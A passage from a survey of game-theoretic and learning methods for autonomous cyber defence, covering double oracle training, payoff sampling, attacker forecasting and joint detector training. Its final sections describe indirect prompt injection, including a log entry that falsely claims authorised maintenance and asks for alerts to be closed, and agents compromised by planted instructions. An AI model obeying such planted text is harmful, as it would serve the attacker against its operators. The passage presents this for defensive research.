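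Palmer and colleagues also changed the algorithm to allow multiple response oracles, so that several training methods can each produce a best response in the same round. They proposed this partly to compare the growing number of published cyber defenders. It should also make the search for attacks more thorough, because one method may find a weakness that another misses. The final defence is a mixture of trained defenders, drawn with the probabilities given by the Nash equilibrium of the restricted game.

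*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster from a UK research programme on autonomous cyber defence, gives results for this approach on two simulators. It defines exploitability as how much the attacker gains by switching from its current methods to the best response that training can find.

| Simulator | Method of finding attacks | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 39.52 | −12.50 |
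| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and alters the best attackers | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The two simulators score payoffs differently, so only the change within each row is meaningful. True exploitability can never be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current strategy and gain nothing. The figure of −12.50 for CAGE 2 means that the newly trained attacker did 12.50 points worse than the attackers already available. Miles describes this result as a 132% reduction that left the attacker "unable to win", but a better attack that the search did not find may still exist.

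The result is still encouraging, because PPO had found an attack that gained 39.52 points against the initial defence, and the final defence evidently dealt with the weaknesses that PPO could find. On PrimAITE, the search found a slightly better attack at the end, but the gain of 0.0036 could be noise, and Miles gives no margin of error.

### Networks with thousands of devices

Larger networks make each best response harder to train. In CyGym, an exploit can target any set of devices, so a ten-device network has 1,023 possible sets of targets and a hundred-device network has about 10^30. Lanier and Vorobeychik designed a double oracle method, DOAR, to handle this. It trains two neural networks, an actor that proposes an action and a critic that estimates the total reward it will lead to. DOAR then improves the proposal with a beam search, which changes one part of the action at a time and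 keeps the few versions the critic scores highest.

This avoids checking every combination, but DOAR still has to consider every device. For very large networks, Lanier and Vorobeychik developed MetaDOAR, which adds a filter to choose the devices that DOAR may act on. At each time step, MetaDOAR does the following:

1. It describes each device with a list of numbers, zᵢ, based on a fixed identifier, how many connections the device has, whether it is visible and whether the attacker owns it.
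2. It converts the player's observation of the whole network into another list of numbers, h.
3. It gives each device the score zᵢ · h + b, where b is a learned constant.
4. It keeps the visible devices with the highest scores and runs DOAR's beam search on those alone.

The number of devices it keeps grows very slowly with the size of the network. In the experiments, it kept one device for a network of 10, three for 1,000 and four for 10,000. Over an episode of 100 steps, a player on the largest network could therefore act on at most 400 different devices.

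The filter learns by predicting the reward from the average score of the devices it selected. If a step goes well, all the selected devices tend to get higher scores in similar situations, whether or not they contributed. Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that this is a rough heuristic. MetaDOAR also saves time by storing the critic's estimates and reusing them when almost the same situation comes up again. It discards a stored estimate when the device or one of its immediate neighbours changes.

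Lanier and Vorobeychik prove a limit on how much the filter can reduce a player's total reward:

loss from filtering ≤ Δ / (1 − γ)

Δ is the most that the player can lose in a single decision when the filter leaves out the best action. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the total loss could be up to 100 times Δ. This limit assumes that the player can work out the true state from its observations, and it ignores errors in the critic and the stored estimates. Δ is also unknown, and could be large if the filter left out an important compromised server.

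The table shows the average payoff per device at the end of training in a CyGym scenario modelled on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against critical infrastructure in the United States. The third column gives the best result from five other learning methods.

| Devices | DOAR | Best other method | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 | 50.01 | 51.52 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 2.27 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
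| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

MetaDOAR had the highest average at every network size, and its memory use stayed at around 1.4 gigabytes. However, each figure comes from only two training runs. On the smallest network, the results varied too much for MetaDOAR's lead over the next-best method to mean much, but the lead is clearer at 1,000 devices.

These results show that double oracle can run on large simulated networks, but they give little evidence of how safe the defender is. The payoffs are averages across both players, so an improvement in either the attacker or the defender could raise them. Lanier and Vorobeychik also did not measure how much a new attacker could gain against the final defence.

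### Choosing which payoffs to simulate

Once a new policy has finished training, the designer still has to measure its payoff against every policy in the opponent's pool. With 14 policies on each side there are 196 pairs, and each pair needs several simulator runs because chance affects the outcome. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, reduce this work with a method called Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS). A player's regret is what it could gain by switching to a better strategy. RWPS simulates the pairs most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the payoffs of the rest:

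1. Give each policy a numerical description that needs no simulation, such as a summary of how it acts in a fixed set of test situations.
2. Train several small neural networks to predict payoffs from these descriptions, using every payoff measured so far. The more the networks disagree about a pair, the less certain the prediction is.
3. Fill the gaps in the payoff table with predictions, and solve many versions of the game in which the uncertain payoffs vary.
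4. Average the equilibrium probabilities across these versions, and adjust them so that every policy has at least a small probability.
5. Score each unmeasured pair with the formula below, and simulate the pair with the highest score. Occasionally simulate a random pair instead.
6. Repeat until the simulation budget runs out.

The score for defender policy i and attacker policy j is:

score(i, j) = pᵢ × qⱼ × σᵢⱼ

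Here pᵢ and qⱼ are the adjusted probabilities of the two policies, and σᵢⱼ is the uncertainty of the predicted payoff. Suppose one pair has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.1, so its score is 0.02. Another has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.5, so its score is 0.0005. RWPS simulates the first pair, even though its payoff is less uncertain, because that pair is much more likely to be played at equilibrium.

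The random choices guard against misleading descriptions, because two policies can behave identically in the test situations and still have very different payoffs. Lanier and colleagues prove that a rule that makes no random choices and relies only on the descriptions and past measurements can miss an important pair indefinitely.

RWPS deliberately leaves some payoffs inaccurate, so it needs a way to tell which errors matter. The standard result, from Tuyls and colleagues, limits each player's regret to twice the largest error anywhere in the table. Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter limit, which for the defender is:

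regret ≤ 2 × max over i: Σⱼ qⱼ |D̂ᵢⱼ − Dᵢⱼ|

D̂ᵢⱼ is the estimated payoff to the defender, Dᵢⱼ is the true payoff, and qⱼ is now the probability of attacker policy j in the computed equilibrium. The sum is the average error for one defender policy, weighted by how often the attacker uses each of its policies. The limit is twice the largest such average. The attacker's limit has the same form, with errors in the attacker's payoffs weighted by the defender's probabilities. If the solver finds only an approximate equilibrium, its error adds to both limits.

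An example is the two-server game with an extra server, worth 1, that neither side uses at equilibrium. If the estimated payoff for "watch the extra server, attack the extra server" is wrong by 5 and every other payoff is accurate to within 0.1, the standard limit on what a player could gain by switching is 10, but the new limit is 0.2. Checking for such a gain requires only the payoff of each alternative against the opponent's actual mixture. The badly estimated payoff is never used, because neither player's mixture includes the extra server.

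The number of pairs that matter therefore depends on how many policies the equilibrium uses. If each side has 14 policies and the equilibrium uses two from each, 52 of the 196 pairs matter.

This limit depends on the true payoffs, so a designer cannot calculate it in practice. Lanier and colleagues also provide a certificate that needs only simulated payoffs. It gives a cautious upper limit on regret, at a chosen level of confidence, by assigning the highest possible payoff to every unmeasured alternative. The designer must first simulate every pair that the equilibrium uses, and simulating more pairs makes the certificate tighter.

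Lanier and colleagues tested RWPS on two artificial games with 21 strategies on each side, small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In one, each strategy has a hidden quality that its description reveals. In the other, a version of Colonel Blotto, each side divides five soldiers among three battlefields. The pools grew from 3 to 14 strategies per side over twelve rounds. The table shows the average final exploitability over 16 runs. Exploitability here is the larger of the two players' possible gains, as a fraction of the payoff range.

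| Method | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Random choice of pairs | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Simulating every pair | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

RWPS was clearly better than the next-best method with the same budget, an older search that starts from the strategies with the lowest known regret. It began with higher exploitability than that search in both games, but overtook it as payoffs from earlier rounds improved its predictions. In the hidden-quality game it did about as well as simulating every pair, with a third of the simulator runs. Simulating every pair was better in Colonel Blotto, where the equilibrium uses 12 strategies on each side and 82% of the pairs in the full game matter. Predicting the missing payoffs accounted for 62% of the improvement over random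 choice, and better choice of which pairs to simulate accounted for the rest.

RWPS also had the lowest exploitability at the smallest budgets on CyGym and on a variant whose hosts are language-model agents. On another simulator, Cyberwheel, it only tied with the other methods that ran simulations. The CyGym test used a fixed pool of six policies on each side, so its exploitability figures cover only the six attackers in that pool. The test also started with 25 of the 36 payoffs already known.

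### Three sources of error

A computed defence can be weaker than it appears if the trained best responses are poor, the payoff estimates are wrong, or an important strategy is missing from the pool. The table gives an example of each in the two-server game, where the best achievable loss is 2.86. The last row includes server C again, which the attacker can reach even though the pool contains no attack on it.

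| Source of error | Example | Calculated worst-case loss | Actual worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak best response | The trained attack on B works only half the time, but a skilled attacker's always works | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Noisy payoff | Too few simulator runs put the loss from an attack on B at 3 instead of 4 | 2.31 | 3.08 |
| Missing strategy | The pool has no attack on C | 2.86 | 6.00 |

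In the first two rows, the defender watches A too often because it underestimates the attack on B. More simulator runs would correct the noisy payoff, but they would not fix the weak attack, because the trained attacker would still succeed half the time. The designer would have to train that attacker for longer or use a different method, as Palmer and colleagues' multiple oracles allow.

A better search might also find the attack on C if the simulator includes that server. If it does not, training cannot find the attack, however long it runs. RWPS's certificate would not reveal the attack either, because the certificate covers only errors in the payoffs of policies already in the pool.

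Exploitability measured within a pool can therefore be far too low. In round 1 of the double oracle example, the attacker's pool contains only "attack A". Against that pool, always watching A has an exploitability of zero, although an attacker who could choose B would gain 4. Training new attackers against the finished defence is a stronger test because it can find attacks outside the pool.

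## Predicting the attacker's next moves during an intrusion

An equilibrium policy limits how much the defender can lose to any attacker in the model, but it gains little when the attacker is predictable. Once an intrusion begins, each alert is evidence about who is attacking, which machines they control and what they want to reach. The defender can use this evidence to choose a response suited to the attacker it probably faces. Forecasts made during an intrusion cover the next few moves of one attack, whereas Colbaugh and Glass forecast how spam would drift over years.

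### Updating a belief about who is attacking

In the two-server game, server A is worth 10 and server B is worth 4. Suppose the defender estimates from past incidents that 80% of intruders are thieves, who attack B, and 20% are saboteurs, who attack A. If the defender watches A, it loses 4 to every thief, an average of 3.2 per intrusion. If it watches B, it loses 10 to every saboteur, an average of 2 per intrusion. With no other information, it should watch B.

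The defender then sees the intruder scan A. Saboteurs scan A first 70% of the time, and thieves do so 10% of the time. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the starting probabilities:

P(saboteur | scan of A) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64

The expected loss is now 6.4 from watching B and about 1.5 from watching A, so the defender should switch to A, as it should whenever the probability of a saboteur is above 2/7, or about 29%. If the intruder had scanned B first, that probability would have fallen to 8% and the defender would have stayed on B.

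A defender that follows this rule loses 0.92 on average over many intrusions, compared with 2 for always watching B and 2.86 for the equilibrium policy. The defender can repeat the update after every move, starting from the previous result. But the calculation depends on knowing how common each type is and how each behaves.

### Estimating which machines the attacker holds

The same rule can track the attacker's position. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, model a defender that sees only alerts and keeps a probability for each possible number of compromised servers. In slightly simplified form, the update is:

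new b(s) ∝ z(o | s) × Σ over s′ and a: b(s′) × π(a | s′) × f(s | s′, d, a)

Here b(s′) is the previous probability that the attacker held s′ servers, and π is the probability that the attacker then made move a. The term f is the probability that this move and the defender's move d led to s compromised servers, and z is the probability of seeing the alerts o in that case. The defender scales the results so that they add up to 1.

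Suppose a server has a 10% chance of being compromised. The defender thinks the attacker tries to exploit it half the time and succeeds in 40% of attempts, so the chance rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.28. The defender then receives an alert that appears 60% of the time on a compromised server and 10% of the time on a clean one, which raises the chance to 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.072) = 0.70. A defender that thought the attacker was inactive would have reached only 0.40 from the same alert. Wrong assumptions about the attacker therefore also distort the defender's estimate of which servers are compromised.

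That difference can change what a defender does. Hammar and colleagues prove that, with a single server, a best response for the defender is to recover the server once the probability of compromise reaches a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, only the first defender would act.

Larger networks have too many possible states for the full calculation. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) instead uses a particle filter, which keeps a sample of possible states and gives more weight to those that fit the latest alerts.

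A neural network can also learn to infer the attacker's moves directly. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for CAGE 2. One network compresses the change between two consecutive observations into a short code, taking account of the defender's action. Another learns to reconstruct the later observation using that code, so the code has to capture what the attacker did. Further networks learn to produce the codes and translate them into named actions.

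The method identified the attacker's move, including the target machine, 95% of the time against B-line and 78% against Meander, whose choices vary more. For the subnet alone, accuracy was at least 97% against both. These figures are for the move the attacker has just made, so the defender still has to predict what comes next. Training required access to the attacker's true actions in the simulator, and each known attacker needed its own model.

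### Predicting the target and the route

In *Machine Theory of Mind for Autonomous Cyber-Defence*, Swaby, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to predict a whole attack from its first moments. In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to infer what others want and believe. The paper's model, GIGO-ToM (Graph-In, Graph-Out), is a graph neural network. It processes a computer network's machines together with the links between them, so it can accept networks of different sizes.

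The task takes place in a simulated office where important users change desks between attacks. An attacker may always want the same user's data, but the machine that holds it changes. The model receives records of one to four earlier attacks by the same attacker, each reduced to five snapshots, and the state of the network in the first two time steps of the current attack. It estimates the probability that each machine is the final target and predicts how the attacker's future presence will be spread across the network.

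The researchers generated 1,000 versions of one scripted attacker, each with its own preferences among the users. Every version knew the network's layout, took the shortest route to its target and faced the same scripted defender. The simulated networks were tree-shaped, with 30 to 90 machines.

For 200 attackers kept out of training, GIGO-ToM predicted the target with an F1 score of 0.69 out of 1 when given four earlier attacks to learn from. A version with a fixed-size output scored less than a tenth of that. Swaby and colleagues consider 0.69 strong because there were 60 possible targets across the networks, but only three machines were valuable in any one attack. The model could apparently identify them, since some forecasts included routes to all three, and a random guess among three would be right a third of the time. Accuracy did not clearly fall as networks grew, but it was lower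 on the two networks with the most branches.

To score the predicted routes, the researchers calculated how far the predicted probabilities would have to move along the network's links to match the true ones:

error = smallest total of (probability moved × links crossed) / links between the two most distant machines

The average error was 0.08 in the hardest setting, long-range forecasting on the 90-machine network. By comparison, a forecast that placed all its probability two links from the right machine, on a network ten links across, would have an error of 0.2. About 20% of forecasts in the hardest setting did not single out one route. The researchers think such forecasts have little value to network operators, though a defender could still protect the machines that the possible routes share.

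GIGO-ToM's performance on unfamiliar networks is unknown, because the test used the same five layouts as the training. The researchers designed two other layouts, with 72 and 54 machines, but left them for later tests. They also did not give the forecasts to a defender, so the study does not measure how much damage accurate forecasts would prevent.

### Revising the model while defending

A forecast can fail because the defender misunderstood the attack from the start. In 2017, security researchers initially mistook the NotPetya malware for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to extortion. NotPetya was designed to destroy, and the mistake delayed effective responses. Hammar and colleagues use this case to argue that a defender should treat its model of the attack as a conjecture and revise it as evidence arrives.

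Their method, conjectural online learning, keeps probabilities for different versions of the game, such as different alert rates, and for how many steps ahead the attacker plans. At each time step, the defender does the following:

1. It uses the latest alerts to update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and draws one conjecture about the game and one about the attacker's planning.
2. It updates its belief about how many servers the attacker holds.
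3. It works out what an attacker who fits the conjectures would do.
4. It looks ahead ℓ steps and finds the actions with the lowest expected cost.
5. It takes the first of those actions and starts again.

The look-ahead in step 4 minimises:

expected value of [c₀ + γc₁ + … + γ^(ℓ−1)c_(ℓ−1) + γ^ℓ J(b_ℓ)]

Each c is the cost of one step, which rises with the number of compromised servers. Recovering servers also adds cost because it interrupts service. J is the estimated cost after the look-ahead ends, assuming the defender then returns to a simple base strategy, and b_ℓ is the defender's belief at that point. This technique, called rollout, improves a strategy only for the current situation, so the defender does not have to solve the whole game.

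A longer look-ahead gives a better guarantee. If the conjectures correctly predict the next ℓ steps, then:

remaining error ≤ [2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ)] × error of the base strategy

An "error" here is the largest gap between a strategy's estimated cost and the best achievable cost. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 18 at ℓ = 1 and first drops below 1 at ℓ = 29. Computing time grows exponentially with ℓ, so the guarantee is weak at practical values of ℓ, although rollout may perform much better than guaranteed.

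Hammar and colleagues also prove that, if the game stops changing, the defender's probabilities concentrate on the conjectures that best fit the alerts. If none of the conjectures is true, the defender settles on the closest one and then chooses its action as if that conjecture were certain.

The researchers ran ten types of attack on an emulated "digital twin" with 64 virtual servers and used the measurements to build simulations. In simulation, their method settled on a strategy faster than current reinforcement learning techniques. On the digital twin, they compared it with Snort, a widely used tool that detects and blocks intrusions. Their method adapted when the pattern of traffic changed, and it beat Snort on several measures, including the share of attacks blocked and the number of client requests served. Because Snort relies on rules that people write, the comparison supports the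 value of adapting to new conditions, but it is weak evidence of how the method would perform against attackers who try to corrupt what it learns.

### Switching policies when the attacker changes

A defender with several trained policies can switch between them when the attacker changes. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, built such a defender for CAGE 2. A behaviour tree is a chart of checks and actions that a program works through in a set order at every time step. In this defender, trained components make the difficult choices within the tree.

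At each step, a neural network with memory reads the last five observations and classifies the attacker as B-line or Meander. If the classification has changed, the tree selects the policy trained with PPO against that attacker. The policy then chooses whether to investigate, place a decoy or repair a machine.

The researchers tested this against an attacker that began as Meander and switched to B-line at a random point between steps 10 and 30. Over 1,000 episodes, a defender that identified the attacker only at the start lost an average of 32.03 points. The switching defender lost 19.56, and one that received immediate notice of the change from the simulator lost 17.84. The classifier achieved about 88% of the improvement possible with immediate notice. However, it had trained on both behaviours, and the attacker switched at random rather than trying to confuse the defender.

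This defender can switch only to policies it already has. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* deals with attackers that gain two new moves, the stealthy exploit described earlier and a denial-of-service attack that floods a machine with traffic. Its behaviour tree helps train the attacker and does not detect changes during an intrusion. The attacker earns rewards for completing each stage of a plan: flood at least three machines to distract the defender, break into an enterprise server, reach the operational server and keep disrupting it. It uses PPO to learn which actions complete these stages. The designers then retrain the defender against the new attacker and the two old attack scripts.

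The table shows the results for KEEP, a defender based on a graph neural network. Before retraining, it scored −14.9 against B-line.

| Attacker's new moves | Steps with disruption, before retraining | Steps with disruption, after retraining | Score against B-line, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 43% | 0% | −19.1 |
| Stealthy exploit | 71% | 8% | −24.9 |
| Both | 63% | 0% | −21.2 |

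Retraining removed most of the damage but made the defender slightly worse against the old attacker. It faced the same learned attacker in testing as in training, so another attacker might find a different way through. The designers also had to know about the new moves and add them to the simulator beforehand.

### Attackers who mislead the forecast

An attacker who knows how a defender makes its forecasts can mislead it by changing its usual behaviour. In the two-server example, suppose saboteurs learn how the defender interprets scans and start scanning B first. The defender lowers its probability that the intruder is a saboteur to 8%, so it watches B, and the saboteur attacks A. The defender loses 10, compared with an expected 2.86 under the equilibrium policy. If saboteurs make up more than about 26% of intruders, following the forecast is worse on average than the equilibrium policy.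 More evidence of the same kind would not help, because each false clue would make the defender more confident in the wrong answer.

There is some evidence of this weakness in CAGE 2. CardiffUni, the winning defender, guesses which script it faces and picks a policy to match. In the study of evolving attackers, neither script ever disrupted the operational server when CardiffUni was defending it. A learned attacker restricted to the original moves disrupted it in 66% of time steps, but never did so against KEEP, which does not choose between policies in this way. The attacker may have exploited CardiffUni's guess, but the two defenders also use different kinds of neural network, and the study did not isolate the cause.

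*Playing Along* (2026) includes a direct test of bluffing, in conversations between language models rather than on a network. The defender tries to work out what the attacker believes and steer it towards false beliefs. Of the attackers tested, the one instructed to bluff was the hardest to fool. Even against this attacker, defenders that judged its beliefs more accurately succeeded more often.

A defender could include deception in its model. If it knew that saboteurs always scan B first, it would put the probability of a saboteur after such a scan at 22% instead of 8%. This is still below the 29% threshold, so it would watch B and lose 2 on average, the same as if it had seen no scan. Solving for an equilibrium can make this correction for every move, because each side's beliefs must match how the other actually plays. In the single-server game that Hammar and colleagues analyse, for example,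 the attacker can see how suspicious the defender is, and under one further assumption its best response is to attack only while suspicion is low. Computing such an equilibrium is generally intractable for larger networks.

Giving more weight to evidence that is hard to fake also helps. A saboteur can scan B with almost no effort, but breaking into B as a feint takes time and may expose the saboteur's tools. Samaddar and colleagues' monitor for unfamiliar situations would be less useful here, since a good feint looks familiar.

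The defender can also set a limit on the worst-case expected loss and follow the forecast only within that limit. To keep the expected loss from an attack on A at or below 4, the defender must watch A at least 60% of the time, even when the forecast points to B. When the forecast points to A, the defender can watch A all the time, because an attack on B would cause a loss of only 4. The table compares this approach with the others, assuming 20% of intruders are saboteurs.

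| Policy | Average loss, no deception | Average loss, saboteurs scan B first | Expected loss to each deceptive saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, ignoring scans | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Follow the forecast, limit of 4 | 2.29 | 2.85 | 4.00 |
| Follow the forecast, limit of 6 | 1.83 | 2.67 | 6.00 |
| Follow the forecast fully | 0.92 | 2.32 | 10.00 |

Following the forecast fully gives the lowest average loss in both cases, but only because saboteurs are rare. The last column shows the average loss if every intruder were a deceptive saboteur. A strict limit therefore suits a defender that is unsure how common each type is, or that could not survive losing A.

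None of the forecasting studies tested such a limit on a network. The attackers in GIGO-ToM's tests always took the shortest route, and Potteiger and colleagues' attacker changed its behaviour regardless of the defender's beliefs. A fair test would train an attacker against the complete defender, including its forecasts, and compare the resulting loss with that of an equilibrium policy on the same network.

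## Training detection and response against the same learning attacker

An attacker can get past an autonomous defender by evading the detector, so that no alert reaches the response policy, or by triggering alerts and exploiting how the policy responds. Hardening only the detector or only the policy may lead the attacker to target the other.

Suppose an attacker can choose between two methods. A quiet intrusion evades the detector 60% of the time, and the response policy stops 90% of the attempts that the detector catches. A noisy intrusion evades the detector only 10% of the time, but it produces so many alerts that the policy stops just half of the attempts caught. If m is the chance that the detector misses an attack and f is the chance that the response fails after an alert, the attack succeeds with probability:

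m + (1 − m) × f

Now suppose hardening the detector cuts its miss rate for quiet intrusions to 20%, and hardening the policy cuts its failure rate against noisy intrusions to 10%.

| Parts hardened | Quiet intrusion succeeds | Noisy intrusion succeeds | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 55% | 64% |
| Detector | 28% | 55% | 55% |
| Response policy | 64% | 19% | 64% |
| Both | 28% | 19% | 28% |

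Against the new detector, the attacker could switch to noisy intrusions and succeed almost as often as before. A test that used only quiet intrusions would wrongly indicate that the detector had more than halved the danger.

The response policy also needs retraining whenever the detector changes, because it learned from the old detector's alerts. If the new detector is more sensitive, it may raise more false alarms, and a policy that restores a machine after every alert would then take healthy machines offline more often.

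### One round of joint training

Joint training treats the detector and the policy as one defender and trains them against an attacker that can target either. The table shows the inputs and outputs of each step in a round.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train the attacker | Fixed copies of the detector and policy, a simulator, and limits on what an attacker can do | An attacker that chooses its moves and how to disguise them |
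| 2. Check its attacks | The new attacker, and rules for what would work on a real network | Valid attacks and the traces they leave |
| 3. Retrain the detector | The new traces, traces of older attacks, and ordinary activity | A detector with new rates of missed attacks and false alarms |
| 4. Retrain the policy | Alerts from the new detector, caused by new and old attackers and ordinary users | A policy suited to the new alerts |
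| 5. Test and store | The new defender, and every attacker so far | A larger archive, and a list of old attacks that work again |

The next round starts with the new defender. The detector can learn from recordings of old attacks, but the policy has to train against the attackers themselves, because a recorded attack doesn't change when the policy makes a different move.

If designers deduct points from the attacker's reward for every alert, the attacker learns to avoid alerts and will never discover attacks that depend on them, such as running noisy scans so that a CAGE 4 defender takes its own machines offline. Rewarding the attacker for the damage that remains after the defender has responded allows it to find both stealthy attacks and attacks that trigger alerts on purpose.

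### Ranking alerts when the attacker knows the ranking

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, trained the response side of this loop and left the detector fixed. Their defender decides which alerts to investigate, because there are far more alerts than it has time for. In each period of the game:

1. Ordinary activity triggers false alerts.
2. The attacker sees which alerts are waiting and launches one or more attacks, within a budget.
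3. The attacks add their own alerts to the pile.
4. The defender sees how many alerts of each type are waiting, but not which are real, and divides a limited number of investigations among the types.

An attack fails if the defender investigates any of its alerts. The attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy and its past investigations, but not which alerts it will pick this time. If an attack adds S alerts of one type, making N in total, and the defender investigates k of them at random, the attack goes unnoticed with probability:

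C(N − S, k) / C(N, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If an attack triggers several types of alert, the probabilities for each type multiply.

Some attacks in the study are much easier to find than others. A brute-force password attack adds 1,230 alerts to about 7,200 false ones of the same type, so investigating ten of these alerts would catch it 79% of the time. A web attack adds only six alerts to about 1,600 false ones, so ten investigations would catch it about 4% of the time.

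The researchers used double oracle to find the defender's strategy and trained each best response with reinforcement learning. They first tested this method on CICIDS2017, a public collection of traffic from ten ordinary desktops and five attacking laptops. They generated the alerts with Suricata, a widely used open-source intrusion detector, and multiplied the number of false alerts by 100 to represent a larger network.

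The learned strategy did about 50% better than dividing investigations equally among alert types, which did much better than following Suricata's priorities. The study's figures help explain why the priorities did so badly. Two of the top-priority types produced about 48,100 false alerts per period, but the defender could investigate only about 1,000 alerts in total. A defender following the priorities would therefore never reach the lower-priority alerts, which were the only ones that four of the seven attacks triggered. An attacker who knew the ranking could use those four attacks without risk.

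The learned strategy lost only about 5% more when the defender misjudged the attacker's budget. It also beat both alternatives against simpler attackers that spread their budget evenly or chose the most damaging attacks first.

A second test used a fraud detector trained on about 285,000 credit card transactions. Tong and colleagues also compared their strategy with two earlier game-theoretic methods, GAIN and RIO, which plan for one period at a time. The new strategy typically did at least 25% better against an attacker trained to exploit each defence. RIO did 8–13% better against the attacker that simply chose the most damaging frauds, but when the defender had a large budget, a well-planned attack could make RIO's result nearly 18% worse.

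Because the detector was fixed, these results are limited evidence of how a full defence would perform. The researchers removed one attack, a distributed denial of service, because it raised no alerts and no ranking could have caught it. An attacker that could learn to evade the detector would try to stop its other attacks from raising alerts too.

### Co-evolution on a simulated chemical plant

Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, trained the detector instead and left the response to human operators. They used a digital twin (a simulation that tracks a physical system) of the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard model of a chemical plant. The twin combines the plant's physical equations with a neural network that corrects the equations' errors.

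The attacker learns through PPO. It observes the plant's temperatures, pressures and flows, along with the detector's latest anomaly score, and it can change the settings of valves and pumps within realistic ranges. Its reward is:

reward = w₁ × disruption − w₂ × highest anomaly score

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between damage and stealth. Three models produce anomaly scores. One is a neural network with memory, which can detect slow trends. Another, an autoencoder, learns to reconstruct normal readings and flags those it reconstructs badly. The third, an isolation forest, flags readings that are easy to separate from the rest. Because only the highest score counts, the attacker gains little unless it keeps all three scores low.

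After each round of attacker training, the detector trains on a mixture of data:

- 50% normal operation
- 20% new attacks
- 10% altered versions of the new attacks
- 20% attacks from earlier rounds

The altered versions change only a few readings, because a real intruder is more likely to control a few sensors than the whole plant.

The attacker found a two-stage attack that the researchers had not programmed. It raised the coolant flow so slowly, over 90 minutes, that the change looked like normal drift. It then changed two valve settings at once, which pushed the reactor into a chain of failures. The original detector missed the attack because neither stage looked dangerous by itself.

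| Attack | F1 before | F1 after | Time to detect before | Time to detect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed sensor data | 0.73 | 0.93 | 450 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Learned stealth attack | 0.65 | 0.89 | Over 1,200 seconds, often missed | 210 seconds |

Removing the network with memory from the trained detector reduced its F1 score on the stealth attack from 0.89 to 0.82, and removing the autoencoder reduced it to 0.80. Using all three models together without joint training scored 0.65, the same as the original detector, so combining models does not explain the improvement.

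However, the final tests did not use an attacker independent of training, so the scores do not show how the detector would perform against a newly trained one. Malikussaid and Sutiyo acknowledge that the main test used attacks on which the detector had trained, but argue that their aim was a process for finding and fixing weaknesses. The coolant attack is good evidence that the process can find them. The comparison also removed all training on these attacks at once, so a single round might have worked as well as repeated ones. Malikussaid and Sutiyo name a physical water-treatment plant as a second test site but give no scores for it.

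### Defenders that read what attackers write

A defender built on a language model can read logs, emails and incident reports, but attackers can write some of that text. The model receives the text and its operator's instructions as a single stream, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the attacker doesn't need access to the model to do it.

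For example, an intruder might send a web server a request containing a note that the machine is under authorised maintenance and that its alerts should be closed. The server records the request in its log, and the defender reads the log when it investigates. If the defender treats the note as true, it both misjudges the evidence and chooses the wrong response. A defender that can isolate machines or reset passwords could do even more damage by following an attacker's instructions.

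Lanier and colleagues model this threat in the Agentic Network Security Game, which extends CyGym to a network whose machines are language-model agents. The attacker compromises an agent by planting instructions in something the agent reads. The attacker chooses the target, how valuable a goal to pursue and one of two methods. The first adds a malicious goal to the agent's work, which still finishes normally, and the attack leaves little trace. The second redirects one of the agent's existing actions, which does more damage but is easier to detect because the legitimate result never arrives. A compromised agent can pass the instructions on to agents that read its output.

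The defender has four main actions:

- **Audit** returns an uncertain signal of whether an agent is compromised. The signal is clearer when the attacker is pursuing a more valuable goal.
- **Reprompt** gives the agent fresh instructions, which is the mildest intervention.
- **Reset** makes the agent safe again but erases what it has learned during its work.
- **Isolate** cuts the agent's connections, which stops the instructions from spreading.

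Neither side observes the full state of the network. The defender has only the audit signals, and the attacker cannot see resets, so it has to probe agents to learn which ones it still controls.

Lanier and colleagues used the game to test RWPS, their method for choosing which payoffs to simulate. Each side had seven policies, and the researchers had already simulated 36 of the 49 payoffs. RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more payoff, while a version that chose payoffs at random needed four. As in the CyGym test, the exploitability figure covers only the attackers in the pool.

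### Training language models against evolving injections

A language-model agent uses the same network to recognise an injection and to choose its next action, so training it against a learning attacker makes both abilities more robust at the same time. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for agents that handle everyday tasks such as banking and travel bookings.

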